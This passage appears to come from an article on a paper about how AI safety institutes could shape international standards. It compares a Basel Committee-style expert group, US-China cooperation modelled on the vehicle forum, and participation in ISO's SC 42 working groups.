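The Basel Committee is a precedent for a small group of experts whose standards spread, but many of its members can write or enforce rules at home. Most AI institutes can only test models and give advice, although the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. According to the paper, most institutes would need broader mandates and more staff. It expressed hope that other countries would copy the institutes' standards, especially if the institutes' own governments made them binding. Without that, the institutes could respond quickly and still have little effect on developers.

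The second model has a partial precedent in the vehicle forum, where American and Chinese officials helped lead the work on automated driving. They had an existing treaty, a shared drafting group and several years to negotiate. On frontier AI, the two governments have released no common text that their experts could develop into a standard. Incident response plans, which the paper suggests, are still a sensible place to start, because both countries could benefit from them without agreeing on which AI models are safe enough to release.

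The third model requires no new forum, because an institute can advise its country's standards body or ask it to appoint one of the institute's researchers to an SC 42 working group. SC 42 has gained participating members since the paper appeared, but no government AI safety institute is among its liaison organisations. An institute's researchers could bring test results that the committee lacks and make it less dependent on company experts, though they would have to work to ISO's slow timetable.
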